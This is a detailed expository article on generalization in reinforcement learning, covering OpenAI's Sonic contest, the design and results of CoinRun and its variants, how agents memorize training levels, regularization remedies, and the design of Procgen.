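According to the same write-up, leaderboard scores varied by as much as 1,000 points in either direction when flyyufelix submitted identical code several times. He thought the main reason was luck early in training, since an agent that happens to find a way past a difficult obstacle goes on to do well, while one that misses it tends to settle on a mediocre route. The final evaluation was less noisy because it averaged over more levels and runs, but the winner's lead over OpenAI's baseline was only 622 points.

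After the contest, flyyufelix learned that changing two hyperparameters of the Rainbow baseline was enough to score about 6,000 on the leaderboard levels, without training on any other levels. That was higher than his own method's score and close to the best on the leaderboard, about 6,400, even though the contest was meant to reward learning from earlier levels. Nichol and colleagues had already written that 1M timesteps might be more than enough to solve a *Sonic* level without transfer.

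The leaderboard may also have led the contestants themselves to overfit. The best score fell from about 6,400 on the leaderboard levels to 4,692 on the final ones. The two sets were probably about equally hard for joint PPO, since flyyufelix's early version scored a little over 4,000 on the leaderboard and OpenAI's baseline scored 4,070 on the final levels. That comparison is rough because the two versions differed in their details, so harder final levels could still explain part of the drop.

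OpenAI blamed the agents' poor generalization on having too few training levels. In its 2019 announcement of Procgen, written after CoinRun had confirmed the problem, OpenAI said that during the contest "agents continually failed to generalize from the limited data in the training set", and that this taught the team how hard generalization in reinforcement learning can be. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues add that progress on the Sonic benchmark was hard to measure.

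The *Sonic* results are consistent with this explanation but could not prove it. That would have required training agents on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels and watching the test scores rise, and only 47 levels were available. Borghi's extra levels didn't prove it either, because he also changed the network and the hyperparameters. The agents' poor scores on many training levels also suggest that the game was too hard for them, whatever the number of levels.

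### What CoinRun changed

In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues call the *Sonic* benchmark their most direct inspiration. Three of their design choices address its weaknesses.

CoinRun and Procgen replaced hand-made levels with generated ones, so researchers can vary the number of training levels and measure how many an agent needs before it generalizes. Researchers can also test on thousands of new levels, so one unusual level like Green Hill Zone Act 2 can no longer determine which method looks better.

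The researchers also made CoinRun much simpler than *Sonic*. It has no doors to open with buttons and no swings that demand perfectly timed jumps. They designed it so that existing algorithms could learn to play nearly perfectly given enough levels and training. So if an agent masters its training levels but does badly on new ones, the game's difficulty is probably not the cause. A low test score on *Sonic* could mean either that the agent had failed to generalize or that it had never learned to play well.

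Finally, they tested agents zero-shot, with no practice on the test levels. On *Sonic*, practice on those levels had let Rainbow nearly match joint PPO without seeing any training levels. However, a zero-shot test cannot measure how quickly agents adapt to new levels, which Nichol and colleagues had built their benchmark partly to study.

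## CoinRun's game, level generator and split by seed

Karl Cobbe, Oleg Klimov, Christopher Hesse, Taehoon Kim and John Schulman built CoinRun at OpenAI. Cobbe, the paper's first author, did the work as an OpenAI Fellow. Hall (2018) describes the fellowship in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* as a six-month apprenticeship that accepted machine learning beginners.

CoinRun works as a test of generalization only if existing algorithms can master it. Cobbe and colleagues report that theirs learn a near-optimal policy for all levels, given enough levels and training. This is true of IMPALA-CNN, which got the coin in over 95% of its attempts at hard new levels after training on an unbounded level set. Nature-CNN got it in only 77% with the same training, so some of its failures probably come from the difficulty of the game.

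### The rules

CoinRun gives a reward only for reaching the coin, so an agent that dies one step short of it scores the same as one that falls into the first chasm. *Sonic* agents earned points for distance, which could mislead them where the route turned back. CoinRun avoids this problem, but an untrained agent has no reward to learn from until it happens to reach a coin. Because the coin is always at the far right, an agent could also learn to run right without learning to look for the coin, and testing it on new levels from the same generator would not reveal the difference.

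The rules don't reward speed either. The only incentive to hurry is a weak one, from the discount factor of 0.999. Waiting 10 timesteps for an enemy to move away reduces the coin's discounted value by about 1%, so it is worthwhile if it improves the odds of survival by more than that. A careful player who has never seen a level can therefore score nearly as well as one who has memorized it.

### How the generator builds a level

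The generator first uses the level seed to pick a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3, with equal odds. The difficulty affects the later random choices, including the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Having nearby seeds doesn't make two levels similar. As an invented example, seed 4,071 might give difficulty 1 and a short, nearly flat level with one saw, while seed 4,072 gives difficulty 3 and a long level with high platforms and several enemies.

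Mixing the difficulties helps the agent learn when rewards are scarce. An agent that acts almost at random will sometimes reach the coin on an easy level, and what it learns there helps it on harder ones. Cobbe and colleagues call this a natural curriculum. They could have trained the agent more efficiently by adjusting the mix to its current skill, much as Justesen and colleagues did in *Frogs*, but they kept the odds fixed for simplicity.

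### What the agent sees

The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image of only the character's surroundings, and it discovers the rest of the level as it moves.

A single picture also doesn't show the character's speed. An agent that sees the character in mid-air can't tell whether it is rising or falling, or whether it is moving fast enough to clear a chasm. Researchers usually solve this by stacking several recent pictures into one input, so that the network can compare positions, or by using a recurrent network, which carries memory from one timestep to the next.

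Cobbe and colleagues instead painted the horizontal and vertical velocity into the picture as two small squares in the upper left corner. Agents could learn the game with the painted squares, stacked pictures or a recurrent network, but they learned fastest with the squares, so the published CoinRun scores come from that version. Results with the other two methods followed the same pattern, but the agents generalized less well.

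The paper calls that last result unsurprising without explaining it. One likely reason is that the painted squares show only the character's speed, while past pictures also show which obstacles the character has already passed, and that helps a network work out which training level it is in.

### Training sets and test levels

For each network design, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on different numbers of levels. Eight had fixed sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 levels, and each episode used a level drawn uniformly at random from the agent's set. The ninth trained on an unbounded set. All nine trained for 256M timesteps, so agents with more levels got more variety in the same amount of practice.

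The researchers then tested each agent zero-shot over 10,000 episodes. They repeated the experiment five times, with new training sets each time. If they had used one set of 100 levels throughout, a draw of unusually representative levels could have inflated the scores of every agent trained on them.

For later comparisons of networks and regularization methods, the researchers trained every method on the same 500 levels, with three runs each. They encouraged others to use the same 500, which the published code selects with one setting. Because the levels are shared, differences between methods can't come from one method getting better training levels. But a method may happen to suit those particular levels, so the code also lets users draw a different 500.

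The same generator builds the training and test levels, but training sets include all three difficulties while the test uses only high-difficulty levels. Cobbe and colleagues chose high-difficulty levels for the test because they separate good agents from mediocre ones more clearly. Only about a third of an agent's training levels are therefore high-difficulty, or roughly 33 in a set of 100.

Part of the generalization gap therefore comes from the harder test. Agents trained on unbounded level sets give an idea of how large that part can be, since they have no fixed set to overfit to. With unbounded training levels, Nature-CNN scored 91% on its training distribution and 77% on the test, a difference of 14 percentage points. For IMPALA-CNN the difference was under 3 points. The difference may not be the same for agents trained on fixed sets, so subtracting it from their gaps would be unreliable.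 It is cleaner to compare the test scores, on hard levels, of an agent trained on 500 levels and an agent trained on an unbounded set.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Cobbe and colleagues report in their announcement that episodes last 100 timesteps on average. At that length, an agent plays about 2.56 million episodes across its training levels.

| Training levels | Visits per level | Timesteps spent in each level |
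|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25,600 | 2,560,000 |
| 500 | 5,120 | 512,000 |
| 4,000 | 640 | 64,000 |
| 16,000 | 160 | 16,000 |
| Unbounded | about 1 | about 100 |

The announcement's figure of "thousands to millions" of visits per level is too high, but it matches the last column for the fixed sets, which runs from 16,000 to 2.56 million. The researchers probably counted timesteps instead of visits.

Agents could have visited each level somewhat more often than the table suggests. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) trained their own agents on CoinRun and found that episodes averaged 45 to 50 timesteps. At that length, an agent would visit each of 100 levels more than 50,000 times and each of 16,000 levels more than 300 times.

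The split by seed relies on chance to keep test levels out of the training set. A seed can take 2<sup>32</sup> values, or about 4.3 billion. In the notes to the published code, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues explain that the program doesn't prevent a training level from appearing in the test because the probability is "negligible". This is clearly right for fixed sets. With 16,000 training levels, the expected number of repeats among 10,000 random test levels is 0.04, so most tests would contain none.

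The agent trained on the unbounded set saw about 2 million levels, or one in every 2,150 possible seeds, so about 5 of the 10,000 random test levels should be repeats. The paper's claim that this agent meets no test level before the test is therefore not strictly true, but 5 levels can change a score by at most 0.05 percentage points. The agent would also have played each of them only once or twice, so it had little chance to memorize them.

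### How an agent memorizes a level

The CoinRun agents have no memory of earlier timesteps, so, unlike the Brute, they can only respond to the current picture. But that picture often contains enough detail to identify the level.

Suppose only one of 100 training levels has a certain background and a tall step just before a chasm. The ground beyond the chasm is out of view and happens to be safe. In one episode the agent takes a running jump, lands and gets the coin, so PPO makes jumping more likely when the network receives that picture. The agent then returns to the level thousands of times, and the jump always works. A player who did not know the level would have to go to the edge and look first. A new level with a similar picture may have a saw where the agent lands.

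PPO's way of collecting experience adds to this. It runs 256 copies of the game at once and records 256 timesteps from each before every round of learning, about 650 episodes in total. With 100 training levels, each round includes six or seven attempts at every level, so training keeps reinforcing what worked on each one. With 16,000 levels, a given level comes up about once every 24 rounds, and the network learns from thousands of other levels in between. Every round still reinforces rules that work across levels, which is probably the main reason larger training sets favour skill.

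Bertran and colleagues formalize this by defining a training level, which they call an *instance*, as a fixed function from sequences of actions to what happens next, including the pictures and rewards. When an agent trains on a limited number of instances, the best policy for that set is to work out which instance it is in and use whatever works there. They compare this to speed-running, in which people race through a game level they know perfectly. A general policy can't beat such a policy on the training set and may do worse, but it does better on new levels. The training reward therefore pushes the agent towards recognizing levels, however good the learning algorithm is.

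They identify two kinds of clue that an agent can use to recognize a training level. One is scenery, such as the background theme. The other is the layout, for example when only one training level has two enemies before the first platform. Layout clues are harder to remove because an agent has to notice enemies and platforms to play.

They also prove a limit on how far apart the rewards on training levels and on new levels can be, on average:

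*average difference ≤ √(2C² × M / n)*

Here *n* is the number of training levels, *C* is a constant set by the size of the possible rewards, and *M* is the mutual information between the policy and the training set, which measures how much one could learn about the training levels by examining the policy. If *M* stays the same, quadrupling the number of levels halves the limit. A policy that contains no information about its training levels has *M* = 0 and an expected gap of zero. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a policy can store a lot of information about its levels and still have a small gap.

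Bertran and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, with 500 training levels, supports the comparison with speed-running. On those levels, an agent trained on an unbounded set took on average 4.7 timesteps longer to reach the coin than the agent trained on the 500. On new levels, the difference shrank to 1.5. Both differences varied widely from level to level, so they are only suggestive. The experiment also used a discount factor of 0.99, so reaching the coin five timesteps sooner raised its discounted value by about 5%. With OpenAI's 0.999, the gain is 0.5%, so the original CoinRun agents had less incentive to finish quickly, though they still benefited from knowing where the dangers were.

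They then tried to make level-specific tricks useless. They divided the 500 levels into 10 groups and gave one network 10 separate outputs, each trained on one group. The agent acted on the average of the 10 outputs, so a trick that worked on a single level influenced only one of them. The average reward on new levels rose to 8.23 out of 10, compared with 7.49 for an ordinary agent with the same penalty on large parameters. The agent trained on the unbounded set of levels got 9.05, so the method closed a little under half of the gap.

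In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks encode which level they are playing. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, including Procgen's version of CoinRun. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the level using only the numbers that the network computes from a picture just before it chooses an action. In CoinRun the classifier was right 22% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The average over all sixteen games was 49%.

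A network may contain this information without using it, since any useful description of the nearby obstacles also contains some information about the level. Garcin and colleagues trained agents more on the levels that were hardest to recognize. In CoinRun, the classifier's accuracy fell to 10.5%, and the score on new levels rose from 8.7 to 9.1 out of 10, while the training score stayed at 9.5. This suggests that recognizing levels was doing some harm. The same change made agents worse in several other games, including *Leaper* and *StarPilot*, where they also scored lower on their training levels. Making levels harder to recognize reduces memorization, but it can also keep an agent from learning the game.

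## What the CoinRun experiments found

Cobbe and colleagues ran the main CoinRun experiment to find out how many training levels an agent needs to play new levels well. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which their agents reached the coin, averaged over five runs. The figures come from the paper's first version (December 2018), in which agents trained on levels of all three difficulties but were tested only on hard ones.

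| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, hard new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, hard new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 30.46 | 99.39 | 30.35 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 36.56 | 99.16 | 54.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 50.57 | 97.70 | 87.23 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 70.25 | 98.04 | 94.39 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 77.16 | 98.11 | 95.51 |

After training on 100 levels, both Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN got the coin almost every time on those levels but less than a third of the time on hard new ones. IMPALA-CNN had no advantage here, probably because 100 levels contain too little variety for it to exploit. It was 18 percentage points ahead on new levels after training on 500 levels, and 37 points ahead after training on 4,000. After training on 2,000 levels, it scored 78.71% on hard new levels, slightly more than Nature-CNN scored with unlimited training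 levels.

Nature-CNN's score on its training levels falls from 99% to about 89% as the training set grows from 100 to 16,000 levels. It can't memorize all of the larger set, and it doesn't play well enough to solve the rest by skill. IMPALA-CNN's training score never drops below 97%.

Cobbe and colleagues report that Nature-CNN overfits substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still noticeably with 16,000. IMPALA-CNN's test score flattens out sooner, at 93.30% with 8,000 levels, and going from 16,000 levels to an unbounded set adds only about one point, which is not much more than the variation between runs. Even IMPALA-CNN needed thousands of levels to reach that plateau, while the *Sonic* benchmark had only 47.

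Random play provides a baseline for the low scores in the top row. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) reports that random button presses averaged 3.28 out of 10 on new levels in the easy setting of Procgen's CoinRun, which means they reached the coin in about a third of attempts. Random play probably succeeds much less often on the hardest levels of the original game. The agents trained on 100 levels had therefore probably learned something useful, but not all of their 30% comes from skill.

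### Why the paper has two sets of test scores

In June 2019, Cobbe and colleagues presented a revised version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its test scores differ a lot from those in the 2018 version for what looks like the same experiment. For IMPALA-CNN with 500 training levels, the test score is 54.84% in the 2018 version and 80.25% in the ICML version. The training scores match throughout, at 99.16% in this case, so the agents are almost certainly the same. The test changed, and in the ICML version it covers all three difficulties.

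If a third of the new levels are hard and the agents solve 54.84% of those, they must solve about 93% of the easier ones to reach 80.25% overall. Hard levels would then account for about three quarters of their failures.

The ICML figure measures how often an agent succeeds on new levels of the kind it trained on. It is also the right figure for the generalization gap as usually defined, because the training and test levels then come from the same distribution. That gap is 99.16 − 80.25, or about 19 points. The 2018 figure measures how well the agent handles hard new levels, and it is better for comparing methods. If a new method raised the score on hard levels from 55% to 75% and left the easier levels unchanged, the score on all levels would rise by less than 7 points.

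The agent's 2018 test score was 44 points below its training score. This gap seems to reflect both overfitting and level difficulty, but difficulty accounts for little of it. The agent failed in under 1% of its training attempts, so even if every failure came on a hard level, it still solved about 97% of the hard training levels. Its gap on hard levels alone is therefore at least 42 points.

After training on 16,000 levels, Nature-CNN scored 89% on those levels and 70% on hard new ones. It may have failed many of the hard training levels too, so the 19-point gap could come mostly from difficulty. Training on an unbounded set of levels raised its score on hard new levels to 77%, which is better evidence that it was still overfitting with 16,000.

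### CoinRun-Platforms

Cobbe and colleagues built two more games to check that the overfitting was not unique to CoinRun. One of them, CoinRun-Platforms, looks similar but is much harder. Its levels are larger, with several coins placed at random on the platforms. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns 9 more. The episode ends when the agent has every coin, when a moving monster kills it, or after 1,000 timesteps.

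The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so it needs to remember where it has been. The researchers therefore added an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network, to IMPALA-CNN. The LSTM also let them leave out the painted squares that show the character's speed in CoinRun.

They trained each agent for 2 billion timesteps, about eight times as long as in CoinRun, and scores were still rising at the end. With unlimited levels, the average score settled at 20 points per level after about 6 billion timesteps, which they judged reasonably close to the best possible. The scores below are averages over three runs of 2 billion timesteps.

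| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unbounded | 15.96 | 15.89 |

The gap between scores on training levels and scores on new levels closes somewhere between 1,600 and 6,400 training levels, and Cobbe and colleagues put the end of overfitting at around 4,000. Scores on new levels keep rising long after that. With 25,600 training levels the gap is practically zero, but agents trained on an unbounded set still score 30% higher on new levels.

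### The implicit curriculum

Scores on the training levels fall from 14.04 to 10.36 as the training set grows to 1,600 levels, then rise to 15.96 as it grows further. The fall is expected from supervised learning, where larger training sets are harder to fit, but the rise is surprising. An agent trained on an unbounded set almost never sees the same level twice, yet it scores higher on its training levels than an agent that has practised the same 100 levels for 20 million timesteps each.

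Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an *implicit curriculum* in the generated levels. CoinRun-Platforms has no difficulty setting, but some levels are much easier than others by chance. Suppose one level in 50 has most of its coins on low platforms near the start. A set of 100 levels then contains two such levels, and the agent can learn a separate route through each. Those routes don't help with the other 98, which it has to work out one by one.

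A set of 100,000 levels contains 2,000 easy ones, too many for the agent to learn a route for each. It gets more reward by learning a rule that works on all of them, such as jumping onto any platform that has a coin. The same rule gets it some coins on harder levels, which is enough reward for it to start learning about monsters, and that helps on harder levels still. As in CoinRun, the agent learns from the easy levels first, but only general skills carry over to the harder ones.

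On this account, 1,600 levels are too many for the agent to learn one at a time in 2 billion timesteps, but too few to push it firmly towards general skills. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it directly, for instance by removing the easy levels from a large set to see whether the rise disappeared.

### RandomMazes

Each RandomMazes level is a square maze with no enemies or jumping. Its side is between 3 and 25 cells long, with every size equally likely. The agent sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it and moves to adjacent empty cells until it reaches the goal, which earns a fixed reward, or until 500 timesteps have passed. Cobbe and colleagues again used IMPALA-CNN with an LSTM and the same procedure as in CoinRun. In the 2018 version, they tested the agents only on mazes with a side of more than 20 cells, which make up about a fifth of the training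 distribution.

Agents needed far more training levels in the maze game than in CoinRun. After training on 1,000 mazes, they reached the goal in 92% of attempts on those mazes and 37% on new ones. With 16,000 mazes, the figures were 99% and 67%. As in CoinRun, training scores rose with the number of levels. The score on new mazes passed 90% only with 64,000 training mazes, and with 128,000 it came within 2 points of the 97.83% reached by an agent trained on unlimited mazes.

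The difference from CoinRun is probably due to memory. A CoinRun agent can usually act well on what it currently sees, but in a large maze the right move depends on which corridors the agent has already tried. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the need to store and recall past experience makes generalization harder, and they wondered whether a different recurrent design would do better than an LSTM. Agents overfitted about as much with smaller images, so the researchers ruled out the explanation that 64 by 64 images are needlessly large for such a plain game.

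RandomMazes has the simplest rules of the three games, but its agents needed the most levels to close the gap. The number of levels an agent needs therefore can't be judged from how complicated a game looks. In their announcement of CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues listed as a question for future research how a game's complexity relates to the number of levels it requires.

### Bigger networks on 500 levels

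The other experiments used the same 500 CoinRun levels and varied the agent, with three runs per method. The researchers published nearly all the results as curves, and in the text they mostly reported which methods helped more without saying by how much.

The researchers first compared network designs. IMPALA-CNN did better than Nature-CNN, as it had in the main experiment, and a larger network they called IMPALA-Large did better still. IMPALA-Large has five residual blocks, compared with three in IMPALA-CNN, and twice as many pattern detectors in every layer. Even larger networks gave diminishing returns and took much longer to train.

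Larger networks overfitted less on CoinRun, even though they have more room to memorize. Cobbe and colleagues point out that supervised learning shows the same pattern, and OpenAI later found it on Procgen too.

They also explain why they did not simply compare how fast each agent learns on an unbounded set of levels. That comparison rewards generalization, because every level is new, but a setting such as a better learning rate can speed up training without improving how well the agent transfers what it learned from a limited set. Training on a fixed set of 500 levels makes it possible to distinguish faster learning from better transfer.

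### Four remedies from supervised learning

The remaining experiments used IMPALA-CNN with its original three blocks. Cobbe and colleagues began with *L2 regularization*, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

*training loss = PPO loss + (w / 2) × sum of the squared parameters*

In the simplest form of training, the penalty shrinks every parameter by a small fraction at each update, so only parameters that keep helping the agent earn reward stay large. A parameter that helps on a single level is reinforced only when that level comes up, while one that helps the agent recognize saws is reinforced all the time. The researchers tried values of *w* from 0 to 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, and 10<sup>−4</sup> worked best, noticeably reducing the generalization gap.

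*Dropout* sets randomly chosen activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, to zero during training, so the network learns to use many activations instead of relying on any one. Dropout also reduced the generalization gap, but by less than L2 regularization. It worked best with a probability of 0.1, which removes about one activation in ten. Agents learned more slowly with dropout, so the researchers trained them for 512M timesteps instead of 256M.

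*Data augmentation* changes the input instead of the network. The researchers used a modified form of Cutout that covers parts of each picture with several rectangles of varying sizes and random colours. This teaches the agent not to depend on any single patch of the screen, such as a distinctive piece of background that identifies the level. The method resembles domain randomization in robotics, where engineers vary the look of a simulation so that a robot trained in it can cope with the real world.

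*Batch normalization* rescales the output of each convolutional layer using the mean and spread of the values in the current batch of images. The network's output for one image therefore depends slightly on the other images in the batch, and this noise is thought to discourage overfitting. During testing the network uses a running average instead, which removes the noise. Both Cutout and batch normalization clearly improved performance on new levels.

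### Random actions and a higher entropy bonus

The largest gains came from randomness in how the agent acts. In *ε-greedy* action selection, the program has probability ε of replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one at every timestep. If ε were 0.1, the program would replace about 10 actions in an average episode of 100 timesteps. Cobbe and colleagues treated this as randomness in the game itself.

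They also tried making the policy itself more random. PPO includes an *entropy bonus*, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions:

*entropy = −Σ p × ln p, summed over all actions*

A policy that always picks the same action has an entropy of 0, and one that chooses evenly between two actions has an entropy of 0.69. The baseline agent already had an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01, and the researchers raised that weight.

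The two methods helped about equally, and each helped more than L2 regularization, dropout, Cutout or batch normalization. They probably helped because randomness makes memorized routes less rewarding. An agent that knows a level can jump past a familiar saw at the last moment, but if a random action may interrupt the approach, a wider margin is safer. A wide margin is also safer on an unknown level. The mazes of Zhang and colleagues had nothing that could kill the agent, which may be why sticky actions raised test scores so little there.

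The comparison is not quite even because the agents in the randomness experiments trained for 512M timesteps, twice as long as those with L2 regularization. The baseline agent began to overfit at around 200M timesteps, so it would have scored slightly higher on new levels if the researchers had stopped training earlier. Cobbe and colleagues also expected the benefit to vary between games and to be smaller in those that already contain a lot of randomness.

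### Combining the methods

An agent trained with Cutout, batch normalization and L2 regularization together did only slightly better on new levels than an agent trained with one of them. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that the three perhaps address similar causes of overfitting. They also had little success combining random actions or a higher entropy bonus with the other methods, and could not explain why.

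With three runs per method, small differences between methods could easily be due to chance. In the main experiment, separate runs of IMPALA-CNN on 500 levels had a standard deviation of 1.45 points on hard new levels. If that also holds for these experiments, two methods with three runs each would need to differ by roughly 2.5 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. Some of the variation in the main experiment came from drawing a new set of 500 levels for every run, so the true threshold may be lower. The deeper network's advantage is far above this threshold, but it is unclear from the text whether the slight gain from combining three methods also exceeds it.

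### Which remedies held up

Within a year, another study got a different result for batch normalization. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the same 500 levels with OpenAI's code and IMPALA-CNN, and tested them on hard new levels. They gave every agent L2 regularization and Cutout, then tested one additional method at a time. Dropout lowered the test score, and batch normalization lowered it most, although OpenAI's best agent had combined batch normalization with L2 regularization and Cutout. Igl and colleagues suspected that batch normalization interacted badly with L2 regularization. Neither group ran any method more than three times, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance.

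Igl and colleagues also explained why noise inside the network could do more harm in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. An image classifier's answers don't affect which images it is trained on, but an agent's actions determine what it sees next. Noise can make the agent choose a bad action, die early and never see the rest of the level. It can also distort PPO's estimate of how much reward to expect from a given position. PPO also compares an action's current probability with its probability when the agent took it, and this comparison becomes less reliable if the noise differed on the two occasions.

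As a remedy, they switched the noise off while the agent plays and while the program estimates future rewards, and used it only in part of the policy update. This reduced the harm from dropout but did not make dropout worth adding. An *information bottleneck*, in which the network passes on a deliberately noisy summary of each picture and is penalized for every bit of information it keeps, did beat L2 regularization with Cutout. It worked best when the researchers also restricted the noise in this way.

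Their argument seems to clash with OpenAI's finding that random actions helped most, since random actions kill agents too. The kind of noise may explain the difference, because dropout disturbs the network's calculations while random actions change only what happens in the game.

L2 regularization has the best record outside CoinRun. In *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) tested six methods on nine simulated control tasks, such as teaching a humanoid figure to walk. They tested each agent on the task it had trained on, so the results don't measure transfer to new levels. With PPO, L2 regularization clearly improved performance on six of the nine tasks, dropout on four, a higher entropy bonus on two and batch normalization on one. Across all four learning algorithms, L2 regularization never made an agent clearly worse, while batch normalization did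 so in two thirds of cases.

None of these methods can supply variety that the training levels lack. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained agents on a single CoinRun level for 100M timesteps and then changed only the style of the background. An ordinary PPO agent always solved the original version but solved the altered versions 34.6% of the time. Success on the altered versions was 34.1% with L2 regularization, 31.5% with batch normalization and 25.3% with dropout, while cutout raised it slightly to 41.9%. It rose to 78.1% when the researchers passed the images through a small extra layer that they repeatedly re-randomized during training, which kept changing the colours and textures. One training level is an extreme case, but the results suggest that augmentation helps most when it imitates the kind of change the agent will meet.

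Later researchers kept data augmentation but fitted it more carefully to PPO. *Data-regularized actor-critic* (DrAC), which Raileanu and colleagues proposed in 2021, leaves PPO's usual loss in place and adds two penalties. *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them as follows, where *s* is a picture and *f(s)* an altered copy of it:

*policy penalty = KL( π(s) ‖ π(f(s)) )*

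*value penalty = ( V(s) − V(f(s)) )²*

Here *π* is the network's action probabilities, *V* is its estimate of future reward, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. The penalties push the network to give the same action probabilities and reward estimate whether or not part of the picture has changed. Cutout leaves the network to learn this without such penalties.

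Many researchers who still want normalization now use *layer normalization*, which rescales the numbers in a layer using that layer's values for a single picture. It does not depend on the rest of the batch, so it avoids the source of noise in batch normalization. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it consistently helps prevent *plasticity loss*, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn new things.

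In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents on Procgen's version of CoinRun in ten rounds. They changed the training data between rounds, for example by replacing the 100 levels with 100 others. Agents that kept their networks from round to round did worse than agents that started with new networks each round, although the new levels came from the same generator. Layer normalization was one of the three most effective remedies.

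The other two are relatives of L2 regularization. One penalizes parameters for moving away from their starting values instead of from zero. The other shrinks all parameters slightly after every update and adds a little random noise. In a simpler grid game, Juliani and Ash found that layer normalization preserved the ability to learn new training data but did not reliably help on test data unless they combined it with one of these two methods.

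Researchers are still developing penalties that favour simpler networks. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) introduces one and applies it to PPO agents trained on 500 hard levels in each of four Procgen games other than CoinRun. The agents ended with higher scores on new levels in *Dodgeball*, *FruitBot* and *StarPilot*, and learned faster in *Jumper*.

Randomness in the agent's choices matters during testing as well as training. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, then tested each agent both by drawing its actions according to the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. In CoinRun, the agents averaged 5.72 out of 10 on new levels when they drew their actions and 3.57 when they always took the most probable one. Keshari could not distinguish the lower score from random play. An agent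 that always does the same thing in the same position may repeat a failed attempt until time runs out, while one that varies its choices eventually gets past the obstacle.

The agents had trained for only 8M timesteps, so their choices were far more random than those of OpenAI's agents, and the difference would probably shrink with longer training. In *FruitBot*, taking the most probable action gave the higher score in all six runs.

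## The design of Procgen's sixteen games

Karl Cobbe, Christopher Hesse, Jacob Hilton and John Schulman released Procgen a year after CoinRun. They explain in the Procgen paper that CoinRun and similar studies had shown intriguing trends, but in too few games to say how widely the trends hold. In their own earlier experiments, for example, agents needed far more training levels in RandomMazes than in CoinRun, so results from either game would have been a poor guide to the other.

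The ALE has many different games but little variety within each. Cobbe and colleagues wanted a collection as varied as the ALE in which every game also had a practically endless supply of levels.

As with the ALE, researchers train a new agent for each Procgen game, so an agent trained on *Maze* isn't expected to play *BigFish*. Having many games helps researchers judge methods. A method that raises scores in most of the sixteen will probably help elsewhere, while one that helps only in CoinRun may depend on a quirk of that game, such as the coin's fixed place at the far right.

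### One large world or many small games

Ten months before Procgen, *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) put all its variety into one three-dimensional world, a tower of up to 100 floors, instead of spreading it across separate games. The agent has to find the way out of each floor, past pits, enemies, block-pushing puzzles and locked doors whose keys are in other rooms. The team came from New York University and the game-software company Unity Technologies.

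A program generates every floor. It first decides the order of tasks, such as finding a key, solving a puzzle and unlocking a door. It then arranges the tasks as rooms on a grid and fills each room from a set of templates. It also picks the lighting and one of five visual themes, which determine the textures and shapes. In the standard test, an agent trains on 100 towers and then plays five others. A stricter test also uses a theme the agent never saw in training.

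After 20M timesteps of training on 100 towers, a Rainbow agent cleared an average of 3.4 floors of a new tower, and a PPO agent cleared 0.8. Human players, all Unity employees, cleared 15.6 after five minutes of practice. When the new tower also had a new theme, the human average fell to 9.3, and every agent averaged less than one floor.

The agents that trained on 100 towers never got past floor 5, where locked doors first appear. Juliani and colleagues suspect that these agents needed a longer memory to keep track of which doors they had found locked. A drawback of testing with one long game is that an agent that cannot handle doors is never tested on the floors above. In Procgen, an agent that fails at the locks and keys of *Heist* can still be tested on the other fifteen games.

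Obstacle Tower was also slow, running at 70 to 101 timesteps per second depending on the floor. At 80 per second, one copy of the game would take 29 days to produce the 200M timesteps that became Procgen's standard training length. Researchers can shorten this by running many copies at once, as Juliani and colleagues did with 50, but that requires more hardware.

OpenAI had a similar objection to *Dota* and *StarCraft*, two strategy games that researchers also used to test agents. Both are very complex, but researchers cannot quickly run an experiment, change something and run it again, and using more than one such game at a time is even harder.

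Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that a single complex world has "certain advantages" but don't list them. One is that an agent in Obstacle Tower has to combine seeing, moving and planning in the same episode, whereas Procgen mostly leaves planning out.

### Design criteria and their costs

Cobbe and colleagues varied the levels of each game as much as its basic design allowed. The level generators usually place an object at any valid position with equal probability. This variety discourages memorization but also makes the games harder to learn, and Cobbe and colleagues report that smaller networks often had difficulty with it.

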